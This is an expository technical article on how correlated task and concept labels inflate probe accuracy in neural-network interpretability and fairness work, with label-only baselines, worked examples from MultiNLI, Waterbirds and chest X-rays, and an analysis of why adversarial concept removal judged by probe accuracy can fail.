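# Probe Accuracy When Task and Concept Labels Are Correlated, and Why a Decodable Concept Need Not Be Used

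## Probes, task labels and concept labels

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the activations carry information about some property of the input. Suppose a network classifies tweets as cheerful or gloomy. Researchers might train a probe to predict the author's gender from the network's activations. Classifying mood is the network's main task, and the correct mood for each tweet is its task label. The concept is gender, and each tweet's concept label is its author's gender.

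A probe's score is easy to misread when the task and concept labels are correlated. If women wrote most of the cheerful tweets in the data, a probe can predict gender fairly well from mood alone, so it will beat chance even on activations that contain no other information about the author. Even a high score that does not come from the correlation would not show whether the network's decisions depend on the concept.

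### Where the questions arose

Language researchers adopted probing to study networks that had no grammar programmed into them. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) dates the first such studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). Studies of translation systems and sentence encoders followed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the same idea for image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. The method is still in use. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities with compressed language models, describes probes placed after each layer of a large language model to predict properties as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code.

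Researchers also used probes when trying to keep classifiers from acting on race, gender or age. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) said that an attribute had "leaked" if a classifier could predict it from the network's activations more accurately than chance. In one unbalanced version of their data, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A probe could predict gender well on this data just by predicting sentiment, so they trained and tested their probes on balanced data.

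Belinkov's survey describes disagreements among researchers about what to compare a probe's score with and how powerful a probe should be, since a flexible one may memorise its training data. Its main criticism is that probing establishes a correlation between activations and a property, but doesn't show whether the network uses that property to make its predictions.

### Representation and probe

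A classifier built on a neural network has two parts. An encoder *h* turns the input *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *h*(*x*), the representation, and a final layer turns *z* into a prediction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, ran the experiments that bear most directly on correlated labels. Their default encoder for real text was RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a great deal of general text, which gives 768 numbers for each input. Their final layer was linear. With two classes it amounts to a weighted sum,

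*s* = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *z* and *b* is a constant. A positive *s* means one class and a negative *s* the other. The final layer receives nothing of the sentence except *z*, so a concept can influence the prediction only through *z*.

A linear probe has the same form, with its own weights fitted to the concept label. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights, runs a set of examples through it, and stores each *z* with its concept label. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights until the probe gives high probability to the right concept labels. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher scores the probe on held-out examples because a probe with enough input dimensions can memorise its training examples.

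Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of held-out examples they classify correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the raw sums *s* instead. It is the probability that a random example with the concept has a higher *s* than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two measures can differ widely when the concept is rare. If 7% of sentences contain a negation word, a probe that gives every sentence the same *s* and labels it "no negation" has 93% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

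### Contradiction and negation

That 7% comes from a real dataset, MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 English sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built it from ten genres, including telephone conversations and travel guides, and describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Crowd workers read one sentence, the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that had to be false (contradiction). Kumar and colleagues merged entailment and neutral, so their task is to decide whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Their concept is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*.

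In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that negation words were strong indicators of contradiction, which makes these two labels correlated. They suspected that workers had used rules of thumb to write false sentences quickly. A simple text classifier that received only the hypothesis chose the correct label out of three for 53.9% of MultiNLI test pairs from familiar genres, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

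The table below shows each combination of task label and concept label. The counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) and cover a training set of 206,175 pairs, with entailment and neutral counted together. The sample hypotheses come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| | Negation word | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | 11,158 pairs (majority group), e.g. "there is no clash about art" | 57,498 pairs (minority group), e.g. "residents are stuck here but they can't go anywhere else" |
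| **No contradiction** | 3,513 pairs (minority group), e.g. "it's better than nothing" | 134,006 pairs (majority group), e.g. "the old man showed amusement" |

The concept is the presence of a listed word, so a sentence with "can't", which is not listed, counts as having no negation. The task and concept labels agree in the majority groups (contradiction with negation, or neither) and disagree in the minority groups. Together the majority groups are larger, but a single minority group can be larger than a single majority group, as in the top row.

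The predictive correlation κ is the share of all examples that fall in the majority groups:

κ = (11,158 + 134,006) / 206,175 ≈ 0.70.

κ runs from 0.5 to 1, because if two labels agree on fewer than half of the examples, swapping the names of one label's values brings κ above 0.5. Each label determines the other at κ = 1, and the labels are unrelated at κ = 0.5 if at least one of them splits the data evenly. Neither label does so in MultiNLI's natural proportions, where a third of the pairs are contradictory and 7% contain a negation word. Two independent labels with these frequencies would still agree on about 64% of pairs, because most pairs would have neither property. The natural κ of 0.70 therefore indicates a weaker association than it seems to. Researchers can set κ in experiments by choosing how many examples to take from each group. For example, a balanced set of 1,000 pairs with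 κ = 0.8 would have 400 in each majority group and 100 in each minority group.

Reliance on a correlation causes errors in the minority groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on MultiNLI in the standard way, using all three labels and therefore six groups. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

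### Task features, concept features and clean classifiers

A representation *z* can contain both concept features and task features. Concept features are the parts of *z* that change when the concept in the input changes, and task features carry information about the task label. Kumar and colleagues simplify by counting every feature that is not a concept feature as a task feature. Their proofs also assume that the two kinds occupy separate coordinates, *z* = [*z*_m, *z*_p], but real networks may not separate them this way.

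Changing only the concept is also difficult. The sentence "there is no clash about art" contradicts its premise, which mentions such a clash. Replacing "no" with "a" removes the negation word, but it also removes the contradiction. For an author's gender, it is not even clear which words to change.

A clean classifier is a main-task classifier whose training prevented it from using the concept. The method comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), which keeps only training examples that share a single value of the concept. If no hypothesis in the training data contains a negation word, negation cannot help the network tell contradictions from other pairs, so training does not reward relying on it. This removes the incentive to use the concept, but a pretrained encoder may have held concept features before it was trained on the task, and some of them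 may survive. Kumar and colleagues mostly used this method, but for some experiments they trained on data with κ = 0.5, because a dataset with one concept value has no majority and minority groups to compare.

### The four datasets

Kumar and colleagues used three collections of real text and one that they made up.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Training data for a clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
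| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | Negation word in the hypothesis | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Tweets with the label "non-Hispanic white" |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length | Sentences of one length |

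They drew 10,000 examples from each real collection, used 80% for training and 20% for testing, and then varied the sizes of the four groups to get datasets with different values of κ.

The Twitter concepts differ in how reliable their labels are and how easily they can be predicted from text. The gender labels in Twitter-PAN16 cover 436 users, and annotators assigned them from names and photographs on LinkedIn profiles. An automatic method assigned the race labels in Twitter-AAE using the author's location and the words of the tweets, so the text is partly the source of the label. This makes race easier to predict. When Elazar and Goldberg trained networks directly on each attribute, they reached 83.9% accuracy for race and 67.7% for gender.

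Synthetic-Text is designed to avoid the difficulty of changing one concept without changing others. Each sentence contains ten random words, either all number words ("seven", "forty") or all ordinary ones ("balloon", "river"). To make a sentence long, the experimenters add the word "pad" ten times. They can add or delete this padding without changing the number words, then check whether the classifier's output changes. The encoder adds up pretrained word vectors and, in some experiments, passes the sum through a small hidden layer.

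### Two puzzles

Kumar and colleagues tried to remove negation from a contradiction classifier by adversarial training, in which a probe learns to predict the concept while the encoder learns to produce representations on which the probe fails. If the method removes the concept, the probe's accuracy should fall to chance, which is 50%. On MultiNLI it stopped falling near κ, and it stayed higher when the two labels were more strongly correlated. The method may have left some of the concept in the representations, or the probe may have been using information other than the concept.

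A probe can also predict a concept from a network's representation when the concept was useless for the network's task. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on other sentences, where a constant guess scores 50%. A probe on one of these encoders reached 82.8%, almost the same as the 82.9% for an encoder of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs with mixed tenses.

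Kumar and colleagues also probed a clean contradiction classifier, trained on data with no negation words, and got different results. When κ was 0.5 in the probing data, the probe for negation scored about 50%, as it should. Its accuracy rose as they raised κ, even though negation had never varied in the classifier's training data.

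## The probe accuracy that label correlation alone produces

Correlation between the task and concept labels is enough to make a probe's accuracy rise with κ, even on a clean classifier. A network that does its main task well must encode the task label in its representation, and when the labels are correlated, a probe can use the task label to predict the concept. The label-only baseline is the highest accuracy a probe can reach using the task label alone.

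### Guessing the concept from the task label

The balanced set of 1,000 sentence pairs with κ = 0.8 has 500 contradictions, of which 400 contain a negation word, and 500 other pairs, of which 100 do. If the representation *z* encodes whether a pair is a contradiction but holds no other information about negation, the probe can do no better than predict "negation" for every contradiction and "no negation" for every other pair. It gets 400 pairs right in each half, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as κ. It is right on all 800 pairs in the majority groups and wrong on all 200 in the minority groups.

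To put this in general terms, let the task label *y*_m and the concept label *y*_p each be 0 or 1. The assumption is that among examples with the same task label, *z* is unrelated to the concept. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Under it, the chance that an example has the concept, given its representation, is

P(*y*_p = 1 | *z*) = P(*y*_m = 1 | *z*) × P(*y*_p = 1 | *y*_m = 1) + P(*y*_m = 0 | *z*) × P(*y*_p = 1 | *y*_m = 0).

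The representation enters this formula only through the chance that the example has one task label or the other. If *z* reveals the task label completely, one of those chances is 1 and the other is 0, and the right-hand side becomes the share of examples in that task class that have the concept. The best guess is the more common concept value in the class, so

baseline accuracy = sum over both task labels of P(*y*_m) × the larger of P(*y*_p = 1 | *y*_m) and P(*y*_p = 0 | *y*_m).

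This limit applies to every probe, linear or not. A more flexible probe or a larger training set cannot raise expected accuracy above it, because under the assumption *z* contains no other information about the concept.

The sum equals κ when the concept value that agrees with the task label is the more common one in both task classes. Balancing the concept label guarantees this, because if exactly half of all examples have the concept, its share cannot be above one half in both task classes or below one half in both. The best guess therefore differs between the two classes, and a guess that follows the task label is right on exactly the examples where the labels agree. Balancing only the task label does not guarantee this, as a version of MultiNLI described below shows.

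### When the task label is only partly readable

Real networks make mistakes on their main task. Suppose the best possible reading of the task label from *z* is right with probability *a*, and that its errors are unrelated to the concept among examples with the same task label. With balanced labels, the probe guesses the concept from the task label it infers. It can be right in two ways: it infers the task label correctly and the labels agree, or it infers the task label wrongly and the labels disagree. Adding the two gives

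accuracy = *a*κ + (1 − *a*)(1 − κ).

For *a* = 0.9 and κ = 0.8, the probe's accuracy, *a*κ + (1 − *a*)(1 − κ), is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. This expression equals 0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(κ − 0.5), which shows the effect of the errors more clearly. At *a* = 0.9, the factor 2*a* − 1 is 0.8, so the probe keeps 80% of its advantage over chance, or 24 of 30 percentage points.

| κ | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.8 |
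|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 74% |

A representation may also encode how certain the task label is, for example by placing doubtful pairs near the classifier's boundary. With balanced labels, this does not improve the probe's accuracy, because the probe's best guess changes only where the more likely task label changes.

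The condition on the errors matters much more. A classifier that relies on negation makes most of its mistakes in the minority groups. In the extreme case, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the 1,000 pairs would make all 100 of its mistakes among the 200 minority pairs. Its predicted label would match the concept on those 100 pairs and on the 800 majority pairs, so a probe given only the predicted label would score 90%, not 74%. Because mistakes that depend on the concept carry information about it, the baseline has to come from the true task labels. A baseline computed from the classifier's own predictions could hide its reliance on the concept.

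### Ranking and information

AUROC has a similar baseline. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what hospitals reveal about patients when they share medical-image representations, derives it. Let π₁ be the share of examples with the concept that have task label 1, let π₀ be the same share for examples without the concept, and let β = π₁ − π₀.

Now use the task label itself as the score, and draw one random example with the concept and one without. The first example ranks higher with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and lower with probability (1 − π₁)π₀. Otherwise the two tie, and a tie counts as half. The result is

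AUROC = 1/2 + [π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀] / 2 = 1/2 + β/2.

If β is negative, reversing the score gives an AUROC of 1/2 + |β|/2. In the set of 1,000 pairs, 80% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 20% of those without one, so β is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.8. When both labels are balanced, the AUROC baseline equals κ.

He and colleagues call this value the imputation ceiling, because knowing the task label lets one impute, or fill in, the concept. They prove that no score computed from *z* can exceed it if *z* is unrelated to the concept among examples with the same task label. The proof also covers representations that carry the task label imperfectly. If a score has an AUROC of *A* for the task label, its AUROC for the concept is 1/2 + β(*A* − 1/2), which is 0.74 when β = 0.6 and *A* = 0.9.

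Their medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task label is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept is a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88%) also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the other images. That makes β about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. Their best probe on the unaltered representations of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, reached 0.934. The representations therefore contained information about tubes beyond what can be inferred from the pneumothorax label.

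Mutual information is a third measure of how much the task label reveals about the concept. A balanced concept label has one bit of uncertainty. Once the task label is known, the remaining uncertainty is H(κ) = −κ log₂ κ − (1 − κ) log₂(1 − κ), so the task label carries 1 − H(κ) bits about the concept. At κ = 0.8 that is 0.28 bits, which is perhaps less than an accuracy of 80% suggests. It is 0.03 bits at κ = 0.6 and 0.53 bits at κ = 0.9.

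Bits are useful here because they add up. If *z* determines the task label exactly, then

I(*z*; *y*_p) = I(*y*_m; *y*_p) + I(*z*; *y*_p | *y*_m),

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The equation holds because anyone who has *z* already has *y*_m, so adding *y*_m to *z* changes nothing, and the chain rule for mutual information then splits the total in two. The first term on the right is the contribution of the correlation between the labels. The second is conditional leakage, the information about the concept that remains among examples with the same task label. A researcher who raises κ by changing the mix of examples can increase the first term while the second stays at zero, and an ordinary probe score does not separate the two.

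If *z* does not determine the task label exactly, the equation needs a third term that subtracts I(*y*_m; *y*_p | *z*), the information about the concept that the true task label would add to *z*. In the example with *a* = 0.9 and κ = 0.8, a representation that contains only the inferred task label carries 0.17 bits about the concept instead of 0.28.

### Where κ misleads

κ can be well above 0.5 for unrelated labels, as the frequencies in MultiNLI illustrated. If two independent labels are each negative for 90% of examples, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so κ is 0.82 even though neither label helps predict the other. A probe would score 90% by always guessing that the concept is absent. The AUROC baseline is 0.5, as it should be for unrelated labels.

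Real datasets differ a good deal in this respect. Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa and colleagues built to study misleading correlations, is a case where κ works well. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, placing 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land in the training set. The usual task is to name the type of bird, and here the background can serve as the concept. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* and the earlier *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) list the same counts:

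| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

Guessing the background from the bird is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Always guessing "land" is right for 74.1%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives slightly different sizes for the two majority groups, 3,486 and 1,069, but they have the same sum, so the baseline is still 95.0%.

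The baseline depends on the data used to score the probe. In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each type of bird on each background, so the bird gives no clue to the background. A probe that relied only on the bird would score 95% on images like those in the training set but 50% on the test set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a milder version of this when they trained a whole network to predict the background. After training with the 95% correlation, the network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds from the test images. The network had learned to recognise backgrounds, but its predictions also depended on the birds.

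In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the concept is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so 94% of the blond people are women. The rest are 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Women are the majority in both task classes, so the best guess is "woman" whatever the hair colour, and that guess is right 58.1% of the time. The correlation therefore does not raise the label-only baseline for accuracy, but it does raise the one for AUROC, to 0.61.

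The correlation in natural MultiNLI is even harder to see from accuracy. Negation words appear in 16% of contradictions and 2.6% of other pairs, so "no negation" is the better guess for both. Always guessing it scores 92.9%, and knowing the task label cannot raise that figure. The accuracy baseline is therefore 92.9% rather than κ, which is only 0.70. AUROC shows the correlation better. Of pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of pairs without one, so β is 0.46 and the AUROC baseline is 0.73. The task label supplies only about 0.04 of the 0.37 bits needed to know whether a hypothesis contains a negation word.

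Balancing the task label does not solve the problem. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) uses a version of MultiNLI with 25,000 contradictions and 25,000 other pairs. A negation word appears in 4,070 of the contradictions and 638 of the other pairs. κ is now 0.57, and because the task label is balanced, the excess over 0.5 reflects a real association. But always guessing "no negation" is right for 90.6% of pairs, and knowing the task label again does not improve that accuracy.

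The next table compares the measures. Its last two columns give the label-only baseline for accuracy and the baseline for AUROC, in that order.

| Data, and what is to be predicted | κ | Constant guess | Best guess from task label | AUROC from task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced example, negation | 0.80 | 50% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Two unrelated labels, each 90% negative | 0.82 | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
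| Waterbirds, background | 0.95 | 74.1% | 95.0% | 0.92 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.55 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0.61 |
| MultiNLI, natural proportions, negation | 0.70 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0.73 |
| MultiNLI, balanced task label, negation | 0.57 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays, chest tube | 0.89 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0.89 |

The near match between κ and the AUROC baseline for the chest X-rays is a coincidence. For a rare concept, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the task label predicts the concept. A researcher can balance the concept label, in which case κ is the right baseline for accuracy, or keep the natural proportions and use AUROC with β.

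### Probing clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues probed clean classifiers on MultiNLI and on Synthetic-Text, where the concept is sentence length. On both datasets, the linear probes scored about 50% at κ = 0.5, and probe accuracy rose with κ.

That score implies that the concept labels in the probing data were close to balanced, because a constant guess would have beaten 50% if one concept value had been much more common than the other. This balance makes κ the right baseline for these experiments.

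They loosely describe the accuracy of such probes as "proportional to" κ. The formula for an imperfectly readable task label is a straight line, (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)κ, that rises from 50% when κ is 0.5 to *a* when κ is 1. Accuracy equals κ only if the task label can be read perfectly from the representation, the concept label is balanced, and there is no conditional leakage. Those conditions are plausible for Synthetic-Text, where number words are easy to recognise. On MultiNLI, where classifiers make more mistakes, the line should lie somewhat below κ.

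Kumar and colleagues also compared each probe's accuracy in the minority groups with that of a clean probe, trained only on examples with a single task label so that it could not learn to rely on that label. The ordinary probes fell further behind as κ rose. This supports the explanation that they were relying on the task label, because predicting the concept from the task label gives the wrong answer in exactly those groups. An ideal probe would switch to this method as soon as κ exceeded 0.5, so the gradual change suggests that real probes only partly pick up a weak correlation.

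Kumar and colleagues also found this pattern in the three collections of real text, including the Twitter data, when they probed clean classifiers at the start of their concept-removal experiments. It held for both RoBERTa and BERT, an older language model. The probes made only one pass through their training data, so a score of 50% at κ = 0.5 shows only that a briefly trained linear probe could not find the concept. A stronger probe might still have found a trace of it left from the encoder's pretraining.

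Label correlation can also inflate a probe's accuracy when the representation does encode the concept. In another experiment, the representation contained concept features, and a probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, where the task label does not help predict the concept. Accuracy rose as κ increased, presumably because the task label helped the probe classify the few examples that the concept features left ambiguous. A researcher who saw only the score at high κ would overestimate how clearly the representation encodes the concept.

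### Dataset leakage

Researchers in computer vision had used a label-only baseline a few years earlier. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) calls this baseline dataset leakage and defines it as how accurately a predictor can infer a person's gender from an image's correct labels alone. The paper adapted the term "leakage" from Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets.

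Wang and colleagues used COCO, whose labels list the objects in a photograph, and imSitu, whose labels name what a person is doing. An image in COCO can have many labels, so a table of four groups can't give the best guess of gender. They instead trained a small neural network to predict gender from the labels, using equal numbers of men and women so that chance was 50%. It reached 67.7% accuracy on COCO and 68.3% on imSitu. They treat such figures as lower bounds on the true leakage because a trained predictor may miss the best rule.

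They then measured model leakage by training another small network to predict gender from the outputs of an image classifier whose task was to recognise objects or activities. The network's accuracy was 70.5% on COCO and 76.9% on imSitu, both above the dataset leakage.

The classifiers' F1 scores were only 54% on COCO and 40% on imSitu (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds). To allow for these errors, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifiers' predictions. Dataset leakage fell roughly linearly as the labels became less accurate, much as the formula with *a* predicts for two balanced labels, and reached 60.5% on COCO and 56.5% on imSitu. Compared with these baselines, the classifiers leaked 10 and 20 percentage points more than their task performance could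 explain.

The adjustment probably exaggerates the gap. The gender predictor received the classifier's raw numerical outputs, while the baseline used yes-or-no labels. A raw output can show that a plate is fairly likely even when the classifier's final answer is "no plate", so it can contain more information about the task labels than a yes-or-no answer with the same F1 score. The comparison with unaltered labels avoids this problem. The predictor still does better with the classifiers' outputs than with the labels, but on COCO the difference is less than three percentage points.

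Wang and colleagues selected images so that each label appeared about equally often with men and women. This reduced dataset leakage to 53.2% on COCO and 54.0% on imSitu, but model leakage was still 63.2% and 74.8%. They suggest that the classifiers had learned features that nobody had labelled. For example, a collection may contain equal numbers of men and women cooking, but show children more often with women than with men overall. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a classifier may come to associate them with cooking, and its outputs would then partly reveal gender through the presence of children.

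### What a score above the baseline shows

If a probe scores above the label-only baseline, the assumption behind the baseline is false. Some examples with the same task label must have representations that differ in a way related to the concept, so the conditional leakage I(*z*; *y*_p | *y*_m) is greater than zero. A score at or below the baseline does not rule out conditional leakage.

The excess also has to be larger than sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 2,000 test examples will usually fall within about 1.8 percentage points of that figure. On 200 examples, the size of the Synthetic-Text test set, the margin is about 5.5 points. A score of 84% against a baseline of 80% would be convincing with 2,000 examples but not with 200.

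A probe can clearly exceed the label-only baseline even if the representation contains no concept features, because the additional information may come from a third property that is correlated with the concept. Suppose that in the balanced set of 1,000 pairs, 90 of the 100 non-contradictions with a negation word come from telephone conversations, but only 10 of the 400 without one do. Suppose also that the representation contains the task label and the genre of the text, but nothing that would change if someone added or deleted a negation word. A probe can then predict "negation" for contradictions and telephone conversations, and "no negation" for everything else. It is right on 400 contradictions, 90 telephone pairs and 390 others, for an accuracy of 88%, compared with 80% for the label-only baseline.

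Similarly, a chest X-ray probe that scores 0.934 against a ceiling of 0.886 may be detecting the tube itself or other signs that a patient has had treatment. Comparing examples with the same diagnosis would remove the task label's contribution but not that of the other signs.

One response is to include the suspected third property in the baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a general baseline that can do this. The researcher lists the simple inputs that might explain a probe's score, then measures how well those inputs alone predict the concept. Garg calls the result the floor and expresses it as R², the share of the concept's variance that the inputs explain. If the only listed input is a balanced task label and κ is 0.8, the floor is 0.36. In the telephone example, the researcher could also list the genre, and the probe's advantage over the floor would disappear.

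The inputs used to compute the floor can change the conclusion about a published result. Garg reexamined four well-known studies that used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, the truth of statements, and the demographics of their users. With a floor computed from the input text alone, some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

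## Why accuracy at that level does not show that the concept is gone

If a representation holds no information about the concept beyond the task label, no probe can be expected to beat the label-only baseline. But a probe may also fail to beat the baseline when the representation does hold more information about the concept. Accuracy depends only on the probe's final guesses, and a representation can contain a good deal of information about a concept without changing any of them. This matters most when researchers try to remove a concept from a network, because they often judge success by a probe's score.

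### A signal that changes no guesses

Take 2,000 sentence pairs with balanced labels and κ = 0.9. Half are contradictions, of which 900 contain a negation word. Of the 1,000 other pairs, 100 do. Suppose the representation contains the task label and one further feature, a noisy negation detector. The detector is on for 85% of pairs with a negation word and for 15% of pairs without one, whatever their task label. The contradictions then divide as follows:

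| Contradictions | Detector on | Detector off |
|---|---|---|
| **Negation word** | 765 | 135 |
| **No negation word** | 15 | 85 |

Negation words are so common among contradictions that "negation" is the better guess even when the detector is off, by 135 to 85. The probe should therefore predict "negation" for every contradiction and, by the same reasoning, "no negation" for every other pair. Its accuracy is then 90%, the same as it would be without the detector.

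More generally, let *q* be the detector's accuracy. When the detector and the task label indicate different values of the concept, the odds that the task label's value is correct are κ(1 − *q*) to (1 − κ)*q*. The task label's value is more likely whenever κ is larger than *q*, so the best possible accuracy is the larger of κ and *q*. At κ = 0.7, the same detector would raise the probe's accuracy from 70% to 85%. As the correlation gets stronger, the baseline rises, and a detector must be more accurate to raise the probe's accuracy above it.

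The detector still carries information about the concept. The task label alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the concept, and adding the detector's state reduces this to 0.32 bits, so the conditional leakage is 0.15 bits. Among contradictions alone, the detector predicts negation with an AUROC of 0.85. Over all 2,000 pairs, an ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.96 with the detector and 0.90 without it. AUROC reveals this difference because it depends on the probe's confidence.

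A score below the baseline does not show that the concept is gone either. If the representation contained the detector and nothing about the task, the best accuracy and the best AUROC would both be 0.85, below the baseline of 0.90, even though all the information in the representation would be about the concept. A removal method that damages the task features can produce a similar representation.

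### Training an encoder against a probe

Adversarial removal trains three parts of a network together: the encoder *h*, the final layer *c*_m that predicts the task label, and a probe *c*_p that predicts the concept. Each part has a loss to reduce, where a loss *L* is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The probe's weights change so as to reduce

*L*(*c*_p(*h*(*x*)), *y*_p),

while the weights of the encoder and the final layer change so as to reduce

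*L*(*c*_m(*h*(*x*)), *y*_m) − *L*(*c*_p(*h*(*x*)), *y*_p).

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the encoder to increase the probe's loss. Programmers usually implement this with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient sent back to the encoder. A multiplier λ sets how much the probe's loss counts.

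The encoder is meant to discard the concept features and keep the task features. If the labels are correlated, an encoder that did exactly this would still leave the probe with an accuracy of about κ. The objective would still reward the encoder for making the probe worse, which it could do only by changing how it represents the task. The probe's final accuracy therefore results from a compromise between two losses and does not measure how much of the concept remains.

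### Two encoders with the same probe accuracy

Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that mixes in the concept can give the probe exactly the same accuracy as one that does not. Their proof starts from a frozen representation with separate task features *z*_m and concept features *z*_p, followed by a trainable linear layer. The final layer is linear too and uses only one weighted sum of its inputs, so the proof can reduce the trainable layer's output to a single number,

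ζ = *w*_m · *z*_m + *w*_p · *z*_p.

The labels are now +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of ζ. The probe multiplies ζ by its own weight and predicts the sign of the result. A clean encoder has *w*_p = 0, so the concept features cannot affect ζ.

The argument has three steps:

1. The task features can separate the task classes perfectly, so a trained clean encoder gives ζ the same sign as *y*_m on every training example.
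2. There is also a mixed encoder, with *w*_p ≠ 0, that classifies every training example correctly. It does so with a wider margin, meaning a greater distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, provided that the concept features predict the task label on the examples nearest the clean boundary.
3. The two encoders therefore give ζ the same sign on every example. The probe's guess depends only on that sign, so its accuracy is the same for both.

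In a simple example of the last step, the clean encoder produces ζ = *y*_m and the mixed encoder produces ζ = *y*_m + 0.3*y*_p. The mixed encoder gives contradictions 1.3 with a negation word and 0.7 without one. It gives other pairs −0.7 with a negation word and −1.3 without one. These signs match the clean encoder's, so the probe's accuracy is κ for both encoders, but with the mixed encoder, adding or deleting a negation word changes the classifier's output.

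This result depends on the probe's threshold being fixed at zero. If the probe could add a constant, it could put the threshold at 1 and pick out the contradictions that contain a negation word. With κ = 0.9, its accuracy on the mixed encoder would be 95%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, would be 0.99 for the mixed encoder and 0.90 for the clean one. The theorem shows that equal accuracy on one restricted probe is poor evidence that two encoders hold the same information, but not that every probe would fail to distinguish them.

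Training depends on losses, so equal accuracy also does not determine which encoder it will favour. A second part of the theorem adds two assumptions. The task and concept labels must agree on the examples nearest the clean classifier's boundary, and the concept features must help the classifier on its hardest examples more than they help the probe on the probe's hardest examples. Under these assumptions, the mixed encoder also does better than the clean one on the combined adversarial objective, so training would not settle on a clean encoder. The proof does not establish where it would settle instead.

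### What adversarial training left behind

Kumar and colleagues tested adversarial removal without these assumptions. They trained each network for 20 passes through the data and tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2. For each dataset and encoder, they kept the value that most reduced the classifier's dependence on the concept without harming its accuracy on the main task.

They measured this dependence with a spuriousness score. It compares the classifier's accuracy in the minority groups, *A*, with that of a clean classifier, *A**:

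spuriousness = |1 − *A*/*A**|.

A classifier that does as well as the clean one in the minority groups scores zero.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every κ compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. In the same experiment, the probe's accuracy stopped near κ, as it would have if the method had removed every concept feature. Anyone who took that accuracy as a sign of success would have accepted a classifier that still depended on negation words. On the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score. No value of λ brought the score to zero, and the results were similar when BERT replaced RoBERTa.

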